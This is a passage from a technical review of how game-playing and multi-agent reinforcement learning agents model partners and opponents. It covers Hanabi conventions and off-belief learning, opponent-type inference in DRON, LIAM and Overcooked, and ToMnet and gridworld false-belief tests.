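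P(f | u) ∝ 1[rule(f) = u] · P(f),

where f is a possible set of cards in the partner's hand, u is the action taken, and the bracket equals 1 if the rule gives u for those cards and 0 if it doesn't. If the newest card had a 30% chance of being playable, a red hint raises the chance to 100% and a discard lowers it to zero. Under this rule, not giving a hint reveals as much as giving one.

The Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 24.17 points. Its beliefs had 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than beliefs based only on the hints' literal content, so its actions conveyed much more than that content. However, it had only a modest lead over agents without a belief component, scoring 23.92 in Bard and colleagues' comparison against 22.73 for the best agent from the method whose codes failed in cross-play. An explicit belief may help, but an agent can evidently play well with copies of itself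 without one.

The public belief, like ReBeL's range for its own card, comes close to a model of what the other player believes. However, the designers built it in, and it does not vary with the partner. It is accurate only if both players use the same network and the same random seed to choose rules.

SmartBot, a hand-written program, also tracks what each player knows, assuming that everyone else is running SmartBot. When that assumption fails, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair SmartBot with their learned agents, SmartBot crashed every time, and simple fixes only produced scores of zero.

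### Off-belief learning

In off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues first train an agent that uses no conventions. This first-level agent takes only the literal information from past actions but still expects its partner to play sensibly from now on. If a hint reveals that a card is green, the agent uses that fact but infers nothing about why its partner gave the hint.

The method adapts Q-learning, in which a network learns Q(a | h), the future score to expect after taking action a with history h. It first trains a belief model on games between random players, to predict a player's hidden cards from that player's history. A random player's choice of hint says nothing about intent, so the model learns only what the rules guarantee. Each training target then takes five steps:

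1. The agent reaches a turn in a real game and chooses an action.
2. The belief model draws a possible hand for the agent, which replaces the real one in an imaginary copy of the game.
3. The program carries out the agent's action in this copy and records the reward, r′ₜ.
4. The partner replies in the copy, using the policy that is being trained, and the program records the reward r′ₜ₊₁.
5. The program adds the network's estimate of the best score available on the agent's next turn:

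G = r′ₜ + r′ₜ₊₁ + maxₐ Q(a | h′ₜ₊₂).

Training moves Q towards G, which prevents private codes. Suppose the partner hints green only when the agent's rightmost card is playable. In ordinary Q-learning, playing that card after a green hint always succeeds, so the agent learns the code. Off-belief learning generates the imaginary hands without regard to the partner's habit. If the card has a 30% chance of being playable given only the hint's literal meaning, playing it succeeds in 30% of those hands. Counting a successful play as +1 and a lost life as −1, the average immediate value of the play is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent learns not to make it.

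The agent still learns to give useful hints because its partner will act on them. Hu and colleagues show this in a small game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without a penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit and earn 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, and in cross-play they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half. First-level off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn a net 5 points with every partner trained by the same method. An agent trained to respond to a completely random partner quits, because a random Bob would not use the information.

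The second level repeats the training with a belief model that assumes first-level play, so an agent can infer, for example, that a partner who passes up a useful action probably has a reason. Each later level builds on the previous one in the same way. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi, and its last column gives scores with partners trained to imitate human games.

| Agent | Own copies | Other training runs | Partners that hint ranks | Partners that hint colours | Human imitators |
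|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

(The partner that hints ranks is itself an Other-Play agent, which explains that method's high score with it.)

The first level's score shows that players can get nearly 21 points without interpreting each other's motives. At this level, players already knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played.

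The higher levels' strong cross-play is limited evidence that the agents model their partners. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has a unique solution, given the level below and a fixed amount of randomness in the policy. Separate runs therefore arrive at nearly the same conventions, so their agents can play well together without adapting to each other. Level 4 averages 7 points less with agents that imitate humans than with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike people, these agents can't adapt to a partner's conventions during a game.

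### Measuring conventions by failed plays

Cross-play scores reveal that agents use conventions but not where they use them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a measure based on individual plays. Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is

gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

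Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight are playable, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail on only 10% of such plays, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

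Across the off-belief hierarchy, the gap between predicted and actual failure rates rises from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. Higher levels play cards that look riskier, so the predicted rate rises from 7.8% to 24.1%, but the actual rate falls from about 6% to about 2%. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares these agents with people who play on the website hanab.live, whose gap is 26.16 percentage points. The gap doesn't measure skill, since these people have a larger gap than level 5 but average fewer points a game (18.52 compared with 24.16). They aren't typical players, because their community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

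Fukushima and Puphal warn that reading a positive gap as evidence of conventions is "an interpretation, not a definition". A partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap. The player who receives the hints may then succeed more often than the literal prediction without having agreed on a code or worked out why the partner chose those hints. A gap of zero does not rule out conventions either, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed will have a gap of zero however much the partner's hints convey.

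In games between people and three older programs, the people played cards with similar predicted failure rates, 38% to 41%, whichever program they were paired with. With one of the two programs that choose hints by reasoning about intent, they failed on 14.4% of plays, 24.1 points below the predicted rate. With the program that does not reason about intent, they failed on 34.4%, only 6.2 points below it. The gap was still smaller with this program when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people across partners. The gap between predicted and actual failure rates therefore partly measures how informative the partner's choices are, and it is weak evidence about the internal processes of the player who receives the hints.

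About three quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards the agent plays immediately after its partner hints their colour. These make up 40.4% of its plays, and they fail 0.8% of the time, compared with a predicted failure rate of 41.1%. The rule "play a card when your partner hints its colour" would produce this pattern without any representation of what the partner believes.

### Hints that point to another card

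The largest difference between people and the agents involves a more elaborate hint that players call a finesse, which Bard and colleagues describe in a game with more than two players. One player tells Carol that she has a 2. It is the red 2, which isn't playable yet, but Carol will probably take it for the white 2, which is playable. Ben, who plays before her, can see that she is about to make a mistake. The hint makes sense only if Ben holds the red 1 and can play it first. In working this out, Ben predicts Carol's false belief.

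In the two-player games that Fukushima and Puphal studied, the convention is to answer a hint about one card by playing another, whose position is fixed in advance. When people played a card right after a colour hint that pointed to another card, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3 points. Such plays after colour hints made up 2.64% of all plays by people and 0.28% of those by level 5. In the clearest cases, where no hint had ever pointed to the card played, the literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but people failed only 5.7% of the time.

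This is strong evidence that the human players share a convention that the agents lack, but weaker evidence that the players reason about beliefs while using it. Ben's reasoning may explain why the convention works, but a player who has been taught the rule can follow it without repeating that reasoning. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief agents may not develop such hints because each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it. If agents at a lower level never hint one card to get another played, the agent at the next level has no reason to read a hint that way.

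### What happens when researchers block a convention

To find out how much the agents depend on their conventions, Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from making certain kinds of plays and had it take its next-best action instead. Blocking any common play disrupts the game, so they also blocked plays at random at the same rate. Blocking the convention that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27, so only about 0.12 of the drop is due to the convention itself.

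Blocking the eight largest contributors one at a time lowers the score by amounts that add up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowers it by 1.84. As with the backup units in the toy guard network, removing one part has little effect while others can take over its function.

When Fukushima and Puphal prevented both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The players made many of the blocked plays a turn later, and these failed no more often than before. When the researchers instead banned all plays of cards that hints had identified only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5.

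The delayed plays suggest that the agent responds to more than the latest hint. The network either retains a conclusion such as "this card is playable" or can reach it again from the record of hints. Either way, the conclusion is about the agent's own card, and the agent can draw it without representing its partner's beliefs. The experiments therefore support the claim that the agent uses the code, but not the claim that it models its partner's beliefs. The performance losses also apply only to these fixed networks, which might find new codes if retrained.

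### Playing with an unfamiliar partner

An agent that meets a new partner can't rely on one fixed set of conventions. Muglich and colleagues trained a belief model on games by several agents with different conventions, then tested it on an agent left out of the training data. The model predicted the hidden cards almost as accurately as one trained on that agent's own games, which suggests that it had learned something general about how hints carry extra meaning.

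They then trained new players to cooperate with a group of six agents, with and without access to the belief model's internal state, and tested them with agents outside the group. The first column gives the original agents' average in cross-play.

| Type of partner | Original agents | Trained with six partners | With the belief model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 6.26 | 10.29 | 12.36 |
| Other-Play | 16.88 | 17.49 | 18.30 |

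For SAD partners, about two thirds of the improvement came from training with varied partners and one third from the belief model. Its contribution was statistically clear for SAD partners and borderline for Other-Play partners. A model trained only on SAD agents also helped with Other-Play partners, which is better evidence of generalisation because the two groups use very different conventions. Still, the average score was only about 12 out of 25, so the agents and their partners still misunderstood each other a lot.

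Muglich and colleagues' model does more than follow a shared code, because it can interpret signals from partners it has not played with before. But it predicts the cards in the player's own hand from the partner's actions. It does not predict what the partner believes about the partner's hand, which a player needs to know when choosing a hint. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a system for the cooking game Overcooked that similarly infers a partner's intent and picks the most compatible of several trained policies.

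Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent watch ten games between copies of its new partner before they play together. An agent that switched from green hints to yellow ones after watching would have learned the partner's convention, but it might represent only how the partner responds to each colour, not what the partner believes.

Hanabi suits a stricter test because an agent always sees its partner's cards and the partner doesn't. A researcher could set up positions in which a green hint, under the shared code, wrongly marks the partner's rightmost card as playable. An agent that expects the mistake should use its turn to prevent it, but it could do so with the rule "after a green hint, my partner plays the rightmost card". The researcher should therefore vary whether and how the partner could discover the error, for example through a later hint about the card's rank or because the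 partner can already see every playable card, and leave some combinations of signal and correction out of training. The agent probably represents what its partner believes about the card if it steps in only when the partner could not have discovered the error, including in the new combinations, and if patching one internal variable changes this choice across all combinations.

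## Testing whether an agent infers what type of opponent it faces

A player's type is a stable trait that shows in its play, such as its strategy, skill or goal. An agent can benefit from recognising an opponent's type only if it trained against opponents of different types. Recognising a type may require little understanding of the other player, because an agent can learn that some opponents attack and others defend without representing why.

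### Inferring a type from three replies

Take the earlier choice between a draw, worth 0, and a move B that wins unless the opponent finds one difficult reply. As before, half of the opponents are weak and find such replies 30% of the time, and half are strong and find them 90% of the time. If q is the probability that the current opponent is weak, the opponent finds the reply with probability 0.9 − 0.6q, so

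V(B) = 1 − 2(0.9 − 0.6q) = 1.2q − 0.8.

B is better than the draw when q is above two thirds.

Suppose the opponent has already faced three similar problems in this game, solving the first and missing the other two. By Bayes' rule, the solved problem multiplies the odds that the opponent is weak by 0.3/0.9, or one third. Each miss multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, or 7.

| What the agent has seen | Odds that the opponent is weak | q | V(B) | Best choice |
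|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% | −0.20 | Draw |
| Solved | 1 to 3 | 25% | −0.50 | Draw |
| Solved, missed | 7 to 3 | 70% | +0.04 | B |
| Solved, missed, missed | 49 to 3 | 94% | +0.33 | B |

A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could do this calculation with a single unit. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the unit would rise by 1.95 after each miss and fall by 1.10 after each solved problem. The agent would play B whenever the unit was above 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The network could learn this from reward, without labels for the opponents' types. If the unit rises too much after a miss, the agent plays B against too many strong opponents and loses reward, and training corrects the weights. But reward depends only on the choice between B and the draw, so a trained network might compute a cruder total.

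A researcher could calculate q exactly from this unit, but the unit is also just a weighted tally of solved and missed problems. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour until the agent meets an opponent unlike either type.

### Networks with a separate part for the opponent

Some designers build a component for the opponent into the agent. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a network that reads the state of the game with another that reads a summary of the opponent's past behaviour. One version of their agent, DRON, passes both networks' outputs to the same later layers. Another uses several "experts":

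Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(o) · Qᵢ(s, a), summed over the experts i.

Each expert estimates the future reward Qᵢ of action a in state s. The opponent network turns the summary o into weights that add up to 1. If it assigns a weight of 0.8 to an expert that estimates 0.5 for an attack and 0.2 to one that estimates −0.5, their weighted average is 0.3.

Training reduces the squared error

(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

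where r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount on later rewards and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Nothing in this formula asks for a correct description of the opponent, so He and colleagues call their method implicit modelling, even though the opponent has its own network.

In the test, DRON played a simple soccer game against a scripted opponent that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. The table gives average rewards, with a goal worth 1 point.

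| Agent | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON with shared later layers | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON with experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

An agent that always knew its opponent's type and played like the matching specialist would average 0.70 over the two opponents. An agent without an opponent network averaged 0.65. The two versions of DRON closed between half and two thirds of that gap, entirely by playing better against the attacker.

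DRON also learned when to buzz in quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players can interrupt a question to answer it. Against people who usually waited until the last quarter of the question, the two versions of DRON averaged 0.81 and 0.56 points, while an agent with no opponent network averaged a loss of 1.01. But DRON's input included each person's average buzzing position, and He and colleagues defined the opponent types by buzzing position, so a probe that read the type from DRON's activations would mostly recover information that was already in the input.

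Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided hand-written summaries. In their method, LIAM, a recurrent encoder reads the agent's own observations and past actions and produces a list of numbers, zₜ. A decoder then tries to reconstruct what the other agent saw and did at that moment. Training reduces

L = (1/H) Σ [(f_o(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log f_π(aₜ | zₜ)], summed over the H steps of an episode,

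where oₜ and aₜ are the other agent's observation and action, f_o(zₜ) is the reconstructed observation and f_π(aₜ | zₜ) is the probability that the decoder gives to the real action. The policy receives zₜ along with the agent's own observation, but reward does not alter the encoder. The other agent's data is necessary only in training, and the agent plays without the decoder.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. In all three, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of a version that could see the others' observations and actions during play than to those of a recurrent agent trained on reward alone. They also trained an agent to identify which of the ten policies it was facing. This agent performed close to LIAM only in a signalling game, where the policies were easy to tell apart. This suggests that the policy's identity is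 not always the most useful thing to infer.

In the signalling game, each of two agents has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. In one episode, the agent was red, but LIAM's decoder initially gave each of the three colours a value of about 0.3. By step 7 the decoder favoured blue, and the agent set off towards the blue landmark. After step 10, the agent had seen how its partner reacted to several messages, and it turned towards the red landmark. Across episodes, the decoder identified the colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps. LIAM therefore holds information about what the agent's partner sees, but this information was part of its training target.

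### Learning types from reward alone

The implicit approach is to give the agent a memory and train it for reward with varied partners or opponents, without explicitly teaching it to identify their types. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this for Overcooked in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each at the start, midpoint and end of training, which gave 96 partners with varied habits and skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, likewise trained against a league of current and past agents, including some trained to find weaknesses in the others.

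With partners from outside the training group, the early versions turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives average deliveries per episode.

| Unfamiliar partner | Trained with all 96 | Trained only with the 32 finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

These scores show that training with varied partners makes an agent more robust, but not that the agent identifies its partner. An agent that learned to do most of the cooking itself would also do well with an untrained partner. Some developers reward identification directly. For example, PACE, which *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses for comparison, adds a reward for recognising the other player.

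*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of inference during a game. Its agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 1 each, two who defect earn 0, and a lone defector earns 2 while the other player loses 1. Half of each agent's training games are against another learning agent. The other half are against an opponent defined by five random probabilities, which are its chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

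The best strategy depends on the type of opponent. Against one that always cooperates, defecting earns 2 points a round. Against one that copies the agent's last move, defecting earns 2 points once and then nothing, so steady cooperation is better. Nobody tells the agent which type it faces, but it moves towards the best response within a single game. Its weights are fixed during the game, so the change must come from its memory.

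When both players were learning agents, they came to cooperate. Weis and colleagues then repeated the training but told each agent its opponent's probabilities, or that the opponent was another learner. Both agents then came to defect, as they also did when the researchers removed the tables. Their explanation is that when an agent adapts during a game, its opponent can learn to steer it into cooperating. When two such agents try to steer each other, both end up cooperating. An agent that knows its opponent from the start has less reason to adapt.

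These comparisons suggest that inference during play affects what the agents learn, but they vary how agents are trained rather than altering a trained agent's memory. One of the two training methods also trains the network to predict its opponent's moves. The other uses reward alone and gives the same overall result, so agents trained that way are better candidates for a probe.

### Choosing among specialists in Overcooked

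A single agent trained with many partners may settle on one compromise strategy instead of adapting to each partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with a letter, and Bob guesses the number or declines. Bob is trained with several Alices, each with her own code, and is told the right answer after every round. As the researchers added more Alices to the training group, a single Bob had more trouble adapting, and a system that chose among specialist Bobs did better.

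For Overcooked, they built the specialists by grouping ten training partners according to how well they cooperated with one another:

s(A, B) = (J(A, B) + J(B, A)) / (J(A, A) + J(B, B)),

where J(A, B) is the score when a player from pair A joins one from pair B. If two pairs score 100 and 80 on their own, and 50 and 40 when mixed, their similarity is 90/180, or 0.5. The researchers trained one specialist for each group of similar partners. They also trained one network per group to predict partners' intentions, and another on all the groups together. During play, the system selects the group whose network has so far agreed most closely with the general one, and hands control to that group's specialist.

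With ten new partners, this system matched or beat a single agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, its lead grew as the researchers enlarged the training group.

In this system, a partner's "intention" is its next use of the button for handling objects, so inferring it means predicting behaviour a few steps ahead. The researchers cut the number of intention categories from 44 to 11 and then to 6, and also tried using the six basic controls instead, such as "move left". Average scores changed little, although the detailed categories did best. Sorting partners into a few groups apparently requires little information about what they want.

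### No single target works everywhere

The choice of what to predict matters more when the agent's policy uses the prediction directly. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) compared four prediction targets: the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. They trained a separate encoder for each target and tested policies that used one encoder at a time.

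| Game | Targets that helped most | Targets that did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Opponent's observation, future state | Future reward |
| Predator and prey | Future reward | Next action |
| Foraging for food | Future reward | Next action |
| Football | Next action was highly competitive | No single target matched the combination |

Each of the four encoders did poorly in at least one game. MIX, a system that learns how much weight to give each encoder, matched or beat all of them in three of the games. In Kuhn poker, it did slightly worse than the encoder for the opponent's observation, which includes the hidden card.

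Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues measured how much each target helped an agent to score, so their result doesn't show which targets a network would learn without instruction. It still matters for choosing probe labels. If a researcher probes a poker agent for the opponent's next action and finds nothing, the agent may still have an opponent model, because it may represent the opponent's card instead. It makes sense to begin with facts that would change the agent's best action, try several of them, and compare each with its own raw-input and untrained-network baselines. Researchers should also report the labels that failed, since trying many labels will sometimes produce a success by luck.

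Future reward is an awkward label because it depends on more than the opponent: a low forecast may mean a strong opponent or a bad position. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore checked whether a linear probe could identify the opponent from the future-reward encoder. It could in all three games tested, and it did better than a probe on an untrained encoder. In Kuhn poker, the probe on the untrained encoder performed close to chance, so nearly all of the opponent information recovered from the trained encoder came from training.

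### Four tests of an inferred type

The simplest test is whether an agent's hidden states cluster by opponent. They did in LIAM's signalling game, although each policy appeared in more than one cluster, perhaps because the states also reflected colours and messages. But clusters can form even if the agent hasn't inferred the opponent's type, because different opponents cause different events and any memory of those events will separate the hidden states. To control for this, a researcher can compare histories that contain the same evidence in a different order. For example, "solved, missed, missed" and "missed, missed, solved" both give odds of 49 to 3 that the opponent is weak. An agent that infers the type should treat these histories alike, while one that reacts to the latest reply will not.

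Another test is to swap the opponent in the middle of a game and time how long the agent takes to respond. *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su et al., 2018) changed policies in a soccer game and found that agents trained to infer others' policies had better and more stable scores than agents without this training. Timing the response adds information that average scores leave out. In the draw-or-B example, the unit rises by an average of 1.03 per problem against a weak player and falls by 0.79 against a strong one. If a strong player takes over after three problems, the agent should need about three more before it goes back to the draw. If the change comes after ten problems, it should need about twelve. An agent that remembers only the last few replies would take equally long in both cases. A slow response can therefore be a sign of good inference, unless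 opponents also changed during training games, since the agent should then have learned to discount old evidence.

The Overcooked system has a similar trade-off. It did better when it used more of the partner's history, but the researchers note that a shorter history would let it respond faster to a partner who changed strategy.

A researcher can also test the agent against a type from outside the training group. If the new opponent finds 60% of the difficult replies, the unit changes by an average of 0.4 × 1.95 − 0.6 × 1.10, or about +0.12 per problem. After 50 problems the agent will typically put the odds at about 400 to 1 that the opponent is weak, and it will play B, which is worth −0.2 against this opponent. An agent that estimated the opponent's success rate directly would settle near 60% and take the draw. This test works only if treating the new opponent as a familiar type leads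 to a worse result. In the Kuhn poker experiment, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues took one unfamiliar opponent from each of six regions, and within a region the same counter-strategy always wins. An agent that had learned the six counter-strategies could therefore succeed by assigning each new opponent to a familiar category.

The strictest test is to copy the inferred type into a new game. A researcher would start the game with the unit set to 2.79, its value after "solved, missed, missed". The agent should then prefer B, though it has seen nothing of this opponent. It should still prefer B after one solved problem and return to the draw after two, when the unit has fallen to 0.60. In a real network, the type is likely to be spread over many activations that also store other facts, so the researcher should change only the part that an identity probe reads and use a random change of equal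 size as the control.

### Why a type is not yet a goal

An agent could pass the clustering, swap and transplant tests with a code that only sorts its training opponents by strategy. For example, each of Weis and colleagues' tables is a list of five probabilities with no goal behind it, so whatever the agent infers about a table can't be a goal. The weak and strong players in the draw-or-B example have the same goal and differ only in skill.

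Such a code can fail when a new partner wants something that no training partner wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent whose training partners differed in habits and skill but all made onion soup, the most efficient dish in that kitchen. When a person who preferred tomatoes started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it.

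Adding tomato cooks to the training group would fix this failure without showing that the agent represents goals, because "tomato cook" could become one more strategy to recognise. The same doubt applies to ToMnet's character vectors and to vectors representing individual human players. An agent that represents a partner's goal should be able to predict the partner's behaviour when the old strategy no longer works. To test this, a researcher could train an agent with tomato cooks in some kitchens and onion cooks in others. The agent would watch a tomato cook in one kitchen, then join that cook in another where it has met only onion cooks and the route to the tomatoes is new. If the agent clears the route before its partner moves, it has applied a known goal to an unfamiliar situation, which it could not do with only a list of strategies from the training kitchens.

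## Running false-belief tests on agents without language

If an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen prepares for a partner who cooks tomatoes, its behavior can show that it represents what the partner wants. To show that it also represents what the partner believes, the test must include a partner with a false belief.

Psychologists create such a case for children with the Sally-Anne test, based on a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has predicted Sally's behaviour from something other than the marble's true location.

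Aru and Vicente point out that the usual versions of the false-belief test depend on language, which game agents don't have. Researchers can instead track the eye movements of infants and apes, and with a network they can read the probabilities it assigns to another agent's next move. *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tests from research on humans and animals and explains how to translate them into gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares.

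In a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent with a limited field of view sees an object it wants. The object then moves, within the agent's view in some trials and outside it in others. A network passes if it predicts that the agent will go to the new location when the agent saw the move and to the old location when it didn't.

### What ToMnet learns about the agents it watches

The best-known test of this kind used ToMnet, an observer network trained only to predict what other agents will do. ToMnet plays no game and earns no reward, so its results show what a network can learn by watching other agents but don't show what an agent learns by playing against them.

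ToMnet's three networks compute

e_char = Σ f(past episode), summed over the agent's past episodes,

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char),

π̂(a) = probability of action a, given x, e_char and e_mental,

where x is the current state of the whole grid, including the parts that the agent can't see. Training reduces −log π̂(a) for the action that the agent really took. This penalty is 0.22 if ToMnet gave the action a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gave it 20%. Similar penalties apply to predictions of which object the agent will end up taking and which squares it will visit.

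Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on several populations of agents. The simplest agents chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, and ToMnet's estimates of those probabilities were close to those from Bayes' rule. Other agents planned a route to their favourite among four objects. If one of them had taken a long path to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the orange object again from anywhere on a new map. If it had only taken the nearest object, ToMnet's predictions were less certain.

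The third population learned by reinforcement learning. Some of these agents were blind, some saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. Each group came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects in its input. ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two types that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed.

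The table shows the average penalty for predicting the next action of new agents in this population. The last column shows the probability that would produce each penalty.

| What the prediction network receives | Penalty | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental-state vector only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character vector only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both vectors | 0.73 | 48% |
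| Both, with the mental-state vector from another example | 1.20 | 30% |
| Both, with the character vector from another example | 1.69 | 18% |

The tests in the last two rows are a form of activation patching, and they show that ToMnet's predictions depend on both vectors. The mental-state vector still may not contain a belief, since a summary of the agent's recent path could also improve the predictions.

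### The object-swap experiment

Rabinowitz and colleagues created false beliefs in agents that had to reach a target square before taking their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the target, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly trading places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could notice a change only within two squares of itself. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid but did not mark what the agent could see.

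In the hand-built version, an agent that prefers the blue object passes it on the way to the target. The researchers then measured how much a swap reduces the probability that the agent turns back to the left, where it saw the blue object:

reduction = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap).

The agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened in their view, but their probability of turning back did not change when it happened out of view. ToMnet predicted this pattern for agents it had not trained on, even though ToMnet itself saw every swap.

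The researchers also compared ToMnet's predictions with and without a swap across randomly generated mazes. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect an agent's next move more than distant ones. But its predictions changed somewhat even for swaps the agent couldn't see, so it had not learned a sharp boundary between seen and unseen swaps. It also predicted that an agent that missed a swap would correct its course later.

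Rabinowitz and colleagues trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where swaps never happened, and its results in the test were qualitatively the same. This is their strongest evidence, because the second ToMnet can't have memorised how agents behave after swaps.

A simpler explanation based on distance is still possible. In these mazes, an agent sees exactly the squares inside its window, so unseen swaps are always distant. ToMnet could have learned that distant squares have little effect on an agent's next move, and otherwise relied on its memory of the earlier grid. That would also explain the blurred boundary.

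A further experiment partly separates sight from distance. The agents had windows of different sizes, and ToMnet had to infer how far each could see from its past behaviour. An agent with a 9-by-9 window can see a swap three squares away, but one with a 3-by-3 window cannot. ToMnet's predictions for the two kinds of agent differed in the right direction, so it had learned something about each agent's range. It could still be using a rule such as "this agent reacts to changes up to four squares away and otherwise returns to where its favourite object was".

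### Adding an output for beliefs

Predictions of behaviour can't reveal a belief that doesn't affect what an agent does next. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore gave the observed agents an extra output that reports, for each object, the probability that it is in each of the 121 squares or absent. They gave ToMnet a matching output and trained it to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It predicted that an agent's report would change after a visible swap and stay the same after a hidden one, though the boundary between visible and hidden swaps was again blurred.

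The result is weaker evidence than it may appear. ToMnet was trained with the agents' reports as labels, so it did not learn to predict beliefs without them, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are rarely available outside a simulation. The agents' reports also have no effect on their actions, because the same memory produces both as separate outputs. ToMnet similarly predicts beliefs and actions as separate outputs, so changing its predicted belief would not change its predicted action. The experiment therefore can't show that ToMnet uses predicted beliefs to predict actions.

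### Agents that compete for food

Agents that act for themselves need a different test, in which the right action depends on what a competitor has seen. Aru and Vicente recommended the experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food, because getting food is a clear goal to reward.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent to play the subordinate. The dominant animal is a figure that faces one direction and never moves. The agent gains 1,000 points for eating food the dominant can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for every step. The best agent received its input and chose its moves relative to its own position and direction. It took the food in 93.38% of the episodes where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the others.

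Agents that received a fixed map, or moved by compass directions, did worse. But the map made it easier for a network to learn whether the dominant could see the food when that was its only task, so the difficulty seems to have been turning this information into movement. Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect whether the dominant saw the food, and the probes did so reliably in three of the four kinds of agent. Accuracy rose from the raw input to the later layers, so training had made the fact easier to decode.

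The fact itself is simple, however. Both animals see everything in the half of the grid in front of them, and there are no obstacles. If the dominant is at d and faces in direction u, it sees food at f whenever

u · (f − d) > 0,

which means that the food is in front of it. The agent can therefore succeed with the rule "don't eat food that is in front of the dominant". The dominant also has no outdated beliefs, since only what it sees now matters. And the researchers tested the agent on the same set of starting positions that it had trained on, so its scores don't measure generalisation to new situations. Labash and colleagues are careful about this. They call the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed extensive training on the task, while chimpanzees and children pass comparable tests without it.

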